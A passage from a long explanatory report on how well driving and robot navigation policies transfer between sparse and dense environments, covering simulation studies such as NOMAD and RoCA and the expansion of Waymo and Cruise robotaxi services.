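| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 64.0% |
| Corridor networks | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 75.0% |
| Mixed maps | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 83.7% |
| All four kinds | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | none left out |

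Mazes were the hardest kind of map. Even the policy trained on them succeeded in only 75.1% of them, and it averaged just 64.0% on the other kinds. The policy trained on mixed maps did best, averaging 83.7%. Its maps came in four styles (scattered obstacles, labyrinths, warehouses and caverns), and many joined open areas to narrow passages, so the policy practised both slowing down for gaps and crossing open floor.

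The transfer gaps show how lopsided most of the moves were.

| Pair of map types | Gap in one direction | Gap in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse and mazes | 71.8 (sparse to mazes) | 14.9 (mazes to sparse) |
| Sparse and corridors | 47.3 (sparse to corridors) | 5.9 (corridors to sparse) |
| Sparse and mixed | 42.9 (sparse to mixed) | 0.8 (mixed to sparse) |
| Mazes and corridors | 31.4 (mazes to corridors) | 24.2 (corridors to mazes) |
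| Mazes and mixed | 51.5 (mazes to mixed) | 16.2 (mixed to mazes) |
| Corridors and mixed | 13.0 (corridors to mixed) | 3.4 (mixed to corridors) |

Policies always lost far more performance when moved off sparse maps than when moved onto them, which supports the basic idea of training in the harder place. But policies moved between mazes and corridor networks, which are both full of walls, lost 24 to 31 points in either direction. Jestel and colleagues suggest that corridors at irregular angles don't prepare a robot for tight right-angled turns. A policy trained in one crowded place may therefore do badly in another, let alone in a sparse one. By the same logic, practice in a city of narrow alleys might not carry over to a city of wide junctions.

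The policy trained on all four kinds of map averaged 91.5%, compared with 86.1% for the best specialist when its average includes the kind of map it trained on. The joint policy had trained on every kind of map in the test, so this result isn't evidence about unfamiliar places. A better experiment would train on three kinds and test on the fourth. The specialist trained on mixed maps comes closest to that, although those maps contain labyrinths and scattered obstacles that resemble two of the other kinds.

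In a small demonstration on a real robot, the joint policy reached its goal in a cluttered room with tables, traffic cones, containers and footballs, none of which it had seen in training. The sparse specialist, placed in a real maze, drove straight toward the goal and hit the dividing wall.

Varied training has to include whatever the target place requires. Li and colleagues found that extra computer-generated maps stopped helping once the test moved to real road scenes. The quadruped study shows that a missing skill can matter more than the density of the training forest. Its imitation policies learned from a planner that steered around trees but never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. When the AI agents added braking and sidestepping to the planner and recorded new demonstrations, the weighted score rose from 78.7 for the starting policy to 91.0. The new policy still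 trained at 0.04 trees per square metre, so the gain did not require a denser forest.

In another experiment, the agents tried to make a policy less sensitive to density. They altered the training observations to imitate other densities and penalised the policy for changing its output in response. The policy became more consistent by relying less on its laser scanner when steering, and its score fell to 74.0.

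None of these studies varies density and variety separately. A study could do so by training one policy on many dense layouts and another on the same number of layouts spread over a range of densities, then testing both across that whole range. Without such a study, we can't tell whether the advantage of mixed maps comes from their range of densities or their range of shapes.

### Learning in the harder place

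Training in a crowded place helps only if the policy learns something there, and reinforcement learning can fail at the start. Suppose a policy has so far learned only to head straight for a goal 20 metres away. In the random-obstacle model, it arrives about two times in three at 0.01 obstacles per square metre, so it gets many rewards to learn from. At 0.16 obstacles per square metre, it arrives about once in 600 attempts, and the collisions that end the other runs give it little information about what would have worked.

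Rewards for partial progress reduce this problem, and all the reinforcement learners in these studies received them. Another remedy is a curriculum, which starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder in stages. Azad and colleagues used a simple one when they moved their drones from an empty arena to cluttered scenes. They did not train a drone in clutter from the start, so we can't tell from their results whether the easy stage was necessary.

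Saleem and Kim did run that comparison, for a simulated car in CARLA. Over the five stages of their curriculum, the routes get longer, the car has less time to correct a mistake before the run ends, and the reward gives more weight to staying on the route and obeying traffic lights.

| Stage | Route length | Training steps | Time allowed off the road | Reward weight on traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
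| 0 | 10–20 m | 60,000 | 7.5 s | 0 |
| 1 | 20–40 m | 90,000 | 4.5 s | 0 |
| 2 | 40–70 m | 100,000 | 2.75 s | 0.5 |
| 3 | 70–100 m | 100,000 | 1.4 s | 0.8 |
| 4 | 100–150 m | 150,000 | 0.9 s | 1.0 |

Three more policies were trained for the same number of steps to find out which part of the curriculum mattered. One was trained with the reward fixed at its final setting, another with the route length and time limits fixed at theirs, and the third with no curriculum. Each policy then drove the same 100 long routes in the training town.

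| | Reward changes by stage | Reward fixed at final setting |
|---|---|---|
| Routes get longer and limits stricter | 99% | 72% |
| Routes and limits fixed at final setting | 90% | 55% |

The policy with no curriculum trained on the test task for all 500,000 steps, while the policy with the full curriculum trained on it for only 150,000. Even so, the policy with no curriculum succeeded far less often. It did learn something, since it covered 87% of the route distance on average, but it often crashed or got stuck before the end.

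Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 90% and 99% may be partly luck. A difference of 44 points is harder to explain by luck, but longer training might reduce it. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of driving at 20 steps per second, and Saleem and Kim acknowledge that the policy with no curriculum may still have been improving when training stopped.

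Starting with easy tasks doesn't guarantee success either. Saleem and Kim also used the same schedule of lengthening routes to train two policies adapted from earlier work. One reached every goal on the shortest routes but only 10% on the longest. The other succeeded in no more than a quarter of its runs at any stage. Both used camera images, and neither was rewarded for following the planned route, which probably explains much of their failure.

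The experiment's main weakness as a test of moving from suburb to city is that its difficult stage isn't crowded, because the simulated town has no other vehicles or pedestrians. The policy succeeded in 99% of runs with laser readings and 98% when Saleem and Kim retrained it without them, so the car could evidently finish its routes without detecting obstacles. One of the adapted methods originally used a curriculum of increasing traffic, which would be closer to a move into a city, but they could not test that curriculum in a simulation without traffic.

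The trained car then drove 100 routes of the same length in each of seven other simulated towns. It succeeded in 98%, 97%, 94%, 93%, 83%, 78% and 68% of runs. Saleem and Kim did not measure how much each town differed from the training town, and they did not train policies in those towns for comparison, so the town with 68% may be hard for any policy. They tested the policies trained without the full curriculum only in the training town, so the experiment can't show whether a curriculum improves transfer.

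The criterion for success is also lenient, because a run counts as a success even if the car ignores a red light. The car drove through 347 of the 986 red lights it met across all eight towns. It drove through 71 of 176 in the training town, where it succeeded in 99% of runs.

A policy that finishes its training in a hard environment may forget how to handle an easy one. Saleem and Kim trained their final policy on long routes for its last 150,000 steps and did not then test it on short ones. Forgetting isn't inevitable, since the drones that finished training in clutter still flew perfectly among five obstacles.

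Mixing easy and hard places throughout training avoids the risk and may also prevent the failed start. Jestel and colleagues' joint policy spent only about a quarter of its runs in mazes, yet it did slightly better there than the maze specialist. No study here compares mixing with a curriculum on the same task, and the quadruped study kept its training density constant, so it did not use a curriculum.

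### Choosing where to train

The best-supported premise is that crowded places contain the situations found in sparse ones, but it holds mainly for fixed obstacles at short range. Whether a policy can learn in a crowded place depends on how it is trained, and the results suggest that easier practice, either before or alongside the crowded training, is a good precaution. The least convincing premise is that sparse places pose no difficulties of their own. It fails for the maze-trained robot and is even less plausible for a car that must drive two or three times as fast as it did downtown.

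A company that trains mostly in a dense city should therefore include some suburban driving, particularly at higher speeds and on long open roads. The joint policy's results suggest that this need not reduce performance much in the city. The company would still have to test the policy in the suburb, and the test may need to be large. Detecting a gap as small as the one between the mixed and sparse specialists on sparse maps (98.7% against 99.5%) would take about 2,200 independent runs per policy. The test should also record speed and journey time, because a policy that drives too slowly on an empty road can still reach its destination every time.

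## Driving policies moved between cities

The experiments in this section move driving policies between real cities, mostly Boston and Singapore, because public collections of recorded drives cover both. The pair is a poor substitute for a suburb and a dense city. Traffic drives on opposite sides of the road in the two cities, and lane widths and driving habits also differ. Traffic density differs too, but neither city's recordings look crowded. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, fitted traffic densities to nuPlan, a large collection of drives from the US and Singapore, and their fits imply averages of about 0.8 vehicles per kilometre of lane in Boston and 0.45 in Singapore.

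Because roads, rules and traffic all change together between cities, tests on pairs of cities can measure how much performance a policy loses overall and how much of that loss a remedy recovers, but not how much crowding contributes to it.

### A two-way test in simulated traffic

Wang and colleagues trained an imitation policy in each of two cities and tested each policy in both. For each city, they used 3,200 nine-second scenes from nuPlan (eight hours of recorded traffic) for training and held out another 800 for testing. The policy receives the car's state and the vehicles and road lines within 100 metres, and it chooses a small change in position and heading ten times a second. The tests are closed-loop, and a run succeeds if the car comes within two metres of its goal within nine seconds.

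| | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston | 55.77% | 42.25% |
| Trained in Singapore | 36.67% | 55.49% |

The raw drop from Boston to Singapore is 13.5 points. Only 0.3 points of that come from the difference in difficulty, which leaves a transfer gap of 13.2 points. The transfer gap in the other direction is 19.1 points. If the 800 scenes were independent, each gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so both gaps are clearly above zero, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

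Transfer explains nearly all of the drop in success rate, but training locally would have removed less than a quarter of the failures in Singapore, where the Boston policy failed in 57.75% of runs and the Singapore policy in 44.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the modest home scores to the small amount of training data, since eight hours of driving is very little for imitation. The coarse set of movements the policy can choose from also contributes. When they replayed the human drivers' actions, rounded to those movements, the cars reached their goals in only 88.26% of Singapore runs. A gap measured with policies this weak may be a poor guide to how much a policy that succeeds 99% of the time at home would lose in a new city.

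The test also leaves out most of the difference in driving habits. Copies of the same policy control every moving vehicle, so when the Boston policy is tested in Singapore, the other cars also run the Boston policy. Wang and colleagues ran a second version in which the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, but those vehicles can't react to the policy.

The gap may look larger than it is because the local policy could have memorised the streets it was tested on. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from one district, and Wang and colleagues split them at random, so the same streets appear in training and testing. The policy has no cameras, but it could still learn to recognise a junction by its shape, which would raise its score.

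The success rate also includes runs in which the car hit something or left the road but still reached its goal, because the simulator lets a car continue after either. These percentages therefore don't measure safety.

### How much the side of the road matters

Wang and colleagues tested whether driving on the wrong side explained the gap by mirroring the maps, so that traffic in each city kept to the side the policy had learned. This raised success by less than two percentage points in each direction, from 42.25% to 43.96% for the Boston policy in Singapore and from 36.67% to 38.20% for the Singapore policy in Boston. Some of the recorded runs do support the explanation. In one Singapore scene, two cars running the Boston policy both drift to their right and collide head-on.

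Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The driving side probably accounts for only a small part of the gap, though the test doesn't prove that it is unimportant, because mirroring a map may introduce oddities of its own. The remedy described below also recovered a lot of performance when the policy moved from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps to the same side. Differences in lane width and junction layout can apparently cause large losses even when the driving side is the same, as it nearly always is between suburbs and city centres.

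### Practice on the target city's map

To adapt the policy to its new city, Wang and colleagues developed a method called NOMAD. It uses no human driving from the target city and works as follows:

1. Start from the imitation policy trained in the source city.
2. Load a lane-level map of the target city into a simulator, with speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density.
3. Place vehicles on the lanes at random and give each moving vehicle a goal further along its route, typically about nine seconds away at its starting speed.
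4. Let copies of the policy drive all the moving vehicles at once, and train the policy on the experience of every copy.
5. Save versions of the policy along the way and choose one to use.

The reward is simple. A car gains 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A policy trained only on this reward could learn to reach goals by driving in ways no person would, so NOMAD also penalises it for moving away from the imitation policy. Training maximises

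J(θ) − 0.08 × E[ D ], where D = Σ π⁰(a | o) × log( π⁰(a | o) / π_θ(a | o) ), summed over actions a

J(θ) is the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective, π⁰(a | o) is the probability that the imitation policy chooses action a after observation o, and π_θ(a | o) is that probability under the policy in training. D becomes large when the new policy gives almost no probability to an action that was likely under the imitation policy. Adding some probability to a new action raises D much less. The penalty therefore preserves most human-like habits while allowing the new movements that the target streets require.

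Training ran for a billion steps, equivalent to about three years of driving, and took 72 hours of computing on Nvidia processors. In Singapore, the best versions succeeded in 87% to 94% of runs, compared with 42% before this training. In Boston, the comparable versions, which started from the Singapore policy, averaged 72% to 89% and varied more between training runs. Wang and colleagues picked these versions using the test scenes, which could have inflated their scores, but success rates were similar on 800 new scenes.

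The next table gives the percentage of all runs that failed in each way, before and after the practice.

| Failure | Boston policy in Singapore | After practice | Singapore policy in Boston | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0 | 0.9 | 26.9 | 2.4 |
| Collided but stayed on the road | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
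| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |

Most of the improvement in Singapore comes from staying on the road, which fits the idea that road layout was the main problem. But Wang and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the locally trained policies, so we can't say how many cars left the road because of the transfer.

NOMAD scored more than 30 points higher in Singapore than the imitation policy trained there, but NOMAD had a billion steps of practice and the imitation policy had none. The gap therefore doesn't show that a policy from Boston works better there than a local one. Wang and colleagues also trained a fairer reference, a policy that learned from Singapore drivers and then practised in Singapore for the same number of steps as NOMAD. It did only modestly better than NOMAD, so with enough local practice, it mattered little whether the demonstrations came from Boston or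 Singapore.

### What the target map adds

To check whether the improvement came from practice in general, Wang and colleagues gave the Boston policy the same amount of practice in Boston and then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the policy with no practice, but its success rate levelled off far below NOMAD's, and its driving became only slightly more human-like.

They conclude that what a policy learns through practice is largely specific to the city. If so, a company can't make up for missing city data by having the policy practise longer on suburban maps, even if simulation is cheap.

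Some of NOMAD's advantage may come from more varied practice. It used randomly generated starting positions and goals, eight for each map segment, while the Boston practice used recorded ones. NOMAD also practised in the district where the tests took place, so its score doesn't show whether the policy could drive elsewhere in Singapore.

Another experiment trained a policy from scratch on the Singapore map, without human demonstrations, using the same reward and no penalty for unusual driving. It eventually succeeded in about 99% of runs, the highest rate in the study. But it scored only about 0.65 to 0.70 on a measure of how closely its driving resembles that of people in the same city, compared with roughly 0.76 for NOMAD and 0.81 for the replayed human actions. The measure combines speeds, accelerations, distances to other vehicles and position on the road. A car that drives unlike a person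 may do well among copies of itself but still surprise people in real traffic.

Even NOMAD became less human-like in its speed and acceleration. During practice in Singapore, that part of its score fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, while the part for keeping to the road rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87. The overall score rose because the gain was larger than the loss.

### What the practice scenes leave out

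NOMAD's practice traffic differs considerably from recorded Singapore traffic. In the median practice scene, every vehicle is moving at the start and the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 124 metres. In the recorded test scenes, half of the vehicles are moving and the distance is 27 metres. This difference is evidence, as Wang and colleagues argue, that they didn't tailor the practice to the test. It also means that the policy had little practice in close traffic, which would be much more common in a dense city.

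Parked cars are a particular weakness. The available maps don't mark where cars park along the kerb, so the simulator can't place them realistically. In one test scene with many parked cars, the adapted policy was so hesitant that it ran out of time. It could easily hesitate in a similar way behind a double-parked van. The policy also behaved erratically when a run began in a car park or access area missing from the map.

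Moderate errors in the density estimate made almost no difference to the method's success rate, but large ones clearly reduced it. In these experiments, both the density and the speed limits came from recorded traffic in the target city, since the maps lacked posted limits. A company without such recordings would need another source, such as road sensors or a database of limits.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that maps can't capture local driving culture, and that their simulator replaces cameras and vehicle dynamics with exact positions and movements. They don't claim that the policies are ready for the road. To check whether the policy relied on habits shared only by its copies, they mixed cars from separate training runs and found no loss in performance. But every car had learned by the same method from the same starting policy, so the check provides little evidence of how human drivers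 would respond.

### Planning errors on recorded drives

Policies that drive from camera images must also handle streets that look different. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how small versions of VAD and SparseDrive transfer between Boston and Singapore, in both directions, on nuScenes. The tests are open-loop and measure the average distance error over three seconds.

RoCA itself is a training method built around a library of typical driving situations. The library contains 7,168 learned descriptions of situations, each paired with a path that a human drove. For a new scene, the method first picks the most similar group of 64 situations and then predicts a path

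predicted path = m + k K⁻¹ W

where m is the average path in that group, k measures how similar the new scene is to each stored situation, K contains the similarities among the stored situations, and W contains each stored path's deviation from m. Paths from similar situations therefore have the most influence. The same calculation, known as a Gaussian process, also gives a variance, which grows when the scene resembles nothing in the group.

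During training, the planner learns to match both these predictions and the human driver. In a new city, the library can supply paths for the planner to learn from even when nobody has recorded how a human drove there. Predictions with high variance carry less weight. The table gives the planning errors in metres.

| Training | VAD, Boston to Singapore | VAD, Singapore to Boston | SparseDrive, Boston to Singapore | SparseDrive, Singapore to Boston |
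|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, source city only | 1.245 | 1.157 | 0.904 | 1.014 |
| RoCA, source city only | 1.178 | 1.006 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| RoCA, then target images without human paths | 1.025 | 0.951 | 0.711 | 0.688 |
| Ordinary, then target images with human paths | 1.193 | 1.105 | 0.544 | 0.671 |
| RoCA, then target images with human paths | 0.946 | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.511 |

Yasarla and colleagues report neither these policies' scores in the city where they were trained nor results for a policy trained only in the target city, so the transfer gap can't be calculated. The closest substitute is a comparison with the policy that received ordinary further training on target data. That training reduced SparseDrive's error by 40% in Singapore and 34% in Boston, but VAD's by only about 4% in each city. Singapore was the harder city for VAD, and Boston was harder for SparseDrive. Given these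 differences, it would be unwise to generalise from either planner to the effect of changing cities.

Even SparseDrive's improvement may partly reflect memory, because the further training in the target city may have included the test streets.

Unlabelled images were surprisingly useful. RoCA without human paths did better than ordinary training with them in five of the eight comparisons of planning error and collision rate that Yasarla and colleagues report. Four of those five involved VAD, which ordinary further training barely helped. Human paths were clearly better for SparseDrive moving to Singapore. The collision rates are also too uncertain to support strong conclusions. SparseDrive's rate in Singapore fell from 0.174% to 0.114% after further training, a difference of fewer than four samples even if all of the roughly 6,000 validation samples in nuScenes came from Singapore.

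Yasarla and colleagues also asked how much target data a company would need to label. They used the variance to select the samples that the library covered least well. With 15% of the Boston training data chosen this way, SparseDrive's error was 0.513 metres, almost the same as with the full set (0.511). In Singapore, the same share gave an error of 0.561 metres, compared with 0.492 for the full set. If this carries over to city centres, a company could save most of the labelling effort by concentrating on streets unlike those in its existing data.

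### Adapting during the drive

A policy could also adapt after being moved to the new city. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three Singapore districts, with and without this adaptation. The tests were again open-loop.

| Test location | Error without adaptation | Error with adaptation | Share of the increase recovered |
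|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | not reported | not applicable |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 9.9% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 35.6% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21.3% |

At each new camera frame, the method slightly changes the network to make its detections more decisive, by moving their probabilities away from 50%, and to make the previous plan agree better with the car's actual movement since then. It can change only 7,680 of the network's 86 million parameters, and must keep them close to their recent average. It then undoes the change unless the changed network would have predicted the latest movement better. For SparseDrive, these steps take about 18 milliseconds per frame. The network returns to its original state at the start of each scene, so it has little time to adapt.

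The increase from 0.61 metres to more than a metre is a raw drop in performance. Fang and colleagues could not measure a transfer gap because they had no policy trained in Singapore for comparison. Harder streets could in principle account for the whole increase, but that seems unlikely, because SparseDrive reached an error of 0.544 metres in Singapore after Yasarla and colleagues trained it further there. They trained and scored the planner differently from Fang and colleagues, however, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

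The Boston figure may also be too low. Fang and colleagues don't say whether they separated the Boston test streets from the training streets, and any overlap would distort all three percentages in the table.

The results may overstate what the method would achieve in service, because a human was driving in these recordings. When the method compares its last plan with the movement that followed, it is learning from a local human driver, a fraction of a second at a time. A robotaxi that drives itself goes roughly where its own plan sends it, so the same comparison would reveal mostly controller errors and couldn't show that the plan was a bad one for Singapore.

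Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on ten Bench2Drive routes with heavy noise added to the camera images. Adaptation raised the driving scores of all five planners by 4 to 9 points. These results concern image quality, not a move between cities. They also probably overstate the method's benefit, because where several configurations were available, Fang and colleagues reported the one that scored highest after adaptation. Most of the gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs of a single model in the same simulator.

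A small set of Singapore scenes has strong interaction between road users, which makes it closer to the conditions of a dense city than most of the data. Without adaptation, the collision rate on these scenes was 1.15%, compared with 0.10% to 0.51% in the three districts as a whole. The figures seem too unreliable for this difference to be worrying, because the rate was only 0.19% on the same scenes with artificially changed brightness, and it's hard to see why worse images would prevent collisions. The set contains less than 5% of the Singapore test data, so a few scenes can probably change the rate a lot.

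### What each remedy needs from the city

The most useful way to compare the remedies is by what a company must collect before or during the move. All the results below are for policies moved from Boston to Singapore.

| Remedy | Needed from the target city | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | Lane map, speed limits, rough traffic density | Success rose from 42% to 87–94% | Closed-loop, exact positions |
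| RoCA without human paths | Camera images | SparseDrive's error fell from 0.904 to 0.711 m | Open-loop, cameras |
| Adaptation during the drive | Live images and the car's own movement | Error fell by 0.07 to 0.16 m, depending on the district | Open-loop, cameras |
| Ordinary further training | Images with human paths | SparseDrive's error fell from 0.904 to 0.544 m | Open-loop, cameras |
| RoCA with human paths | Images with human paths | SparseDrive's error fell from 0.904 to 0.492 m | Open-loop, cameras |

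The table doesn't show which remedy is best, because the methods were tested on different tasks. NOMAD's result is by far the most impressive, but its policy didn't have to find lanes or vehicles in camera images. The other methods were tested on finding them, without any driving.

A map is the easiest local data to obtain. It should help with the features it contains, such as narrow lanes and unfamiliar junctions, but it doesn't show whether local drivers let a robot merge. Camera images can help the policy recognise streets and vehicles that look different, but without human paths they don't show what a good driver would do there. Demonstrations show both how the streets look and how people drive on them, but they are harder to collect. Wang and colleagues cite the British company Wayve, whose large models still need local demonstrations where traffic is very different from the training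 data.

A car that collects images in a new city usually has a human driver, and recording the driver's path adds little to the cost, which weakens the case for using unlabelled images. Yasarla and colleagues point out that turning large driving logs into clean paths takes time, so unlabelled images can be useful in the first weeks. They would also be useful later, when the robotaxis drive themselves and there is no human path to copy.

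For a move from a suburb to a city centre, the most promising plan is probably to combine these sources. The policy could first practise on the city map, then train further on a modest amount of local driving from streets unlike those it has trained on. The practice would need pedestrians, parked vans and much closer traffic than NOMAD's simulator had. Nobody in these studies tried the combination.

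## What robotaxi services show about the move to dense cities

Robotaxi services have already expanded from suburbs to a dense city while carrying passengers, which none of the experiments described so far attempted. Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company whose car hit the child in Santa Monica, opened its driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix and now covers the whole of San Francisco. Its record is the closest thing to direct evidence about this kind of move, but it isn't a transfer test, because Waymo changed its vehicles and software along the way, decided for itself when each area was ready, and had no system developed only in San Francisco for comparison.

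### From the Phoenix suburbs to all of San Francisco

Waymo began carrying volunteers around the Phoenix area in 2017. According to Waymo (2020), it opened driverless rides there to the public on 8 October 2020, in a service area about the size of San Francisco. The suburbs were an easy place to start. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* describes wide streets, few pedestrians or cyclists, and sunshine almost every day.

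Waymo introduced its San Francisco service in stages. From August 2021, selected members of the public could ride with a specialist behind the wheel. In March 2022, Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) reported the first rides without a specialist, for employees only. Full Stack Economics compared the service area with a map of Uber and Lyft trips and found that the service excluded the north-east of the city, including downtown, where the trips were most concentrated. In downtown Phoenix, Waymo began driverless rides for selected testers on 30 August 2022. *Waymo Launches Driverless Rides in Downtown Phoenix* (Hope, 2022) describes the area as busier than the suburbs, with more complex traffic.

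In December 2022, members of the public could take driverless rides in a large part of San Francisco, and employees could already ride anywhere in the city, according to Waymo (2022). In May 2023, Waymo gave its testers access to Fisherman's Wharf and North Beach, two crowded neighbourhoods in the north-east (Waymo, 2023). By August, over a thousand riders were using the service across the whole city, according to Waymo (2023), and the company opened it to everyone the following June (Waymo, 2024). Waymo took almost three years to get from a public service in the suburbs to public rides throughout a dense city.

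Waymo then expanded faster. Los Angeles followed in November 2024, and on a single day in February 2026 Waymo announced public service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (*Ready to Ride*, 2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities in September.

Several of these later moves went from a dense city to more spread-out ones. Full Stack Economics had expected Waymo to expand from Phoenix to sprawling cities such as Dallas, but Dallas came years after San Francisco. The quick launches are therefore weaker evidence about moving from suburb to city than about the reverse. They fit the pattern Jestel and colleagues found in simulation, where policies lost far less performance when moved onto sparse maps than off them. But by 2026 Waymo also had more vehicles, more data and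 more practice at launching, and any of these could have shortened the work.

### Freeways came last

Waymo was cautious about assuming that practice in a dense city had prepared its system for freeways, even though freeways normally have no pedestrians, double-parked vans or crossing traffic. In January 2025, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that driverless freeway rides in Los Angeles would start with employees only. In November 2025, Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced public freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, more than two years after the public service covered all of San Francisco. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master" in a statement quoted in KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

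A car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, so a sensible company would want stronger evidence before letting it drive on freeways without a human driver. The delay alone therefore doesn't show that the system drove badly there.

In May 2026 Waymo suspended all freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had entered freeway construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents and reports that the cars drove past ramp closure signs. According to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026), NHTSA gave two possible causes: the system could miss closure signs or prioritize avoiding other hazards.

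Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into another construction zone. The next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

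Waymo's cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, by the company's count in Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, so lack of practice with roadworks in general can't be the explanation. Speed may be part of it. With the braking figures used earlier, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 85 metres from 65, so at freeway speed it has to recognise a closed road from much further away. Thirteen incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many freeway zones the cars handled correctly. The error rate per zone might be no higher than on city streets, but the problem came back after Waymo had worked on it for months.

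A separate recall in May, over flooding, also involved speed. Fox Business reports that on higher-speed roads, a car that detected standing water might slow down without stopping. In April, an empty robotaxi drove on into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. As a temporary remedy, Waymo narrowed the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is designed to operate, to exclude more situations where a fast road might be flooded.

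These cases are evidence against the premise that sparse places make no demands of their own. They are weaker evidence about ordinary suburbs, where Waymo's cars drove on fairly fast roads years before they used freeways.

### Where to start

There are good reasons to open in the suburbs. Wide, quiet streets give an immature system more room to recover from its mistakes. The company can also remove the human driver sooner, and then learn things it can't learn from supervised driving, such as what to do when an empty car gets stuck. Dolgov said in the March 2022 announcement that Waymo's earlier experience had allowed it to enter San Francisco "quickly and with confidence". This is the company's account of its own success, but the order of events is consistent with it.

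The suburbs posed problems too. The Information reported that Waymo had trouble in suburban Phoenix with unprotected left turns, where a car crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, and that its overly cautious cars had been hit from behind.

The weakness of the suburban strategy may be mostly commercial. Full Stack Economics points out that suburbs have few customers per square mile and that most residents own cars, so robotaxis sit idle and drive long distances between passengers. Taxi services make money in crowded places. A company that starts in the suburbs therefore postpones the harder task of driving in dense cities, and it may earn little in the meantime.

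Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, took the opposite approach. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, argued in an October 2017 blog post that testing in dense places such as San Francisco gives the cars tougher challenges than suburban streets do (summarised in Claims Journal's *Waymo Robot Cars Need Little Human Help as GM Makes Big Leap*, 2018). In a later interview, reproduced in *GM, Honda are betting Cruise founder Kyle Vogt can lead*, he said that certain zones (probably construction zones) came up 30 to 40 times more often for Cruise's cars in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Cruise gave these figures in support of its own strategy, but it is easy to believe that such zones are more common in San Francisco.

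A system can learn to handle a situation much faster in a city where it occurs 30 times as often. Suppose one kind of blocked lane occurs once every 250 miles in San Francisco and once every 7,500 miles in suburban Phoenix (the rates are invented). To collect 1,000 examples, a test fleet would need to drive 250,000 miles in San Francisco but 7.5 million in Phoenix. Frequency also affects what engineers choose to work on. Vogt said that in Phoenix "you can just write that off as a problem", whereas in San Francisco a team encounters it every day and has to fix it.

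Early test results don't settle which approach worked better. A disengagement is when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over. In reports to California covering the year to November 2017, Claims Journal found 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.8 for GM. But if GM's miles were on much harder streets, its system could have been just as good. GM's rate had fallen from about 18 the year before, which could mean that its fleet was learning to drive in a difficult place or that its safety drivers had become slower to take over.

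*Why Cruise's self-driving cars are still in first gear* (Vanian, 2022) reports that Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. Waymo followed about ten months later, although opening dates don't show how much of the city each service covered or at what hours. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

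Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision because it clears the lane. Here it was the worst available action, because someone was underneath the car and the car hadn't detected them. Dense traffic makes such a sequence more likely, since cars and pedestrians are close together and one crash can quickly lead to another. But one crash, even a terrible one, isn't enough to show that Cruise was wrong to start in a dense city.

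The two strategies also differed more in where the public first rode than in training. Waymo launched in the suburbs, but its engineers had long been learning from San Francisco. The company had been driving there for over twelve years before it invited the city's first public testers, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in San Francisco* (2021).

### Crash rates by city

Early safety claims were based on too few miles to support firm conclusions. In August 2023, Waymo said that its first million driverless miles had produced no reported injuries. A fleet with a true rate of three injury crashes per million miles would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of having none over that distance.

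The most useful independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The main difficulty in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even crashes they should. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

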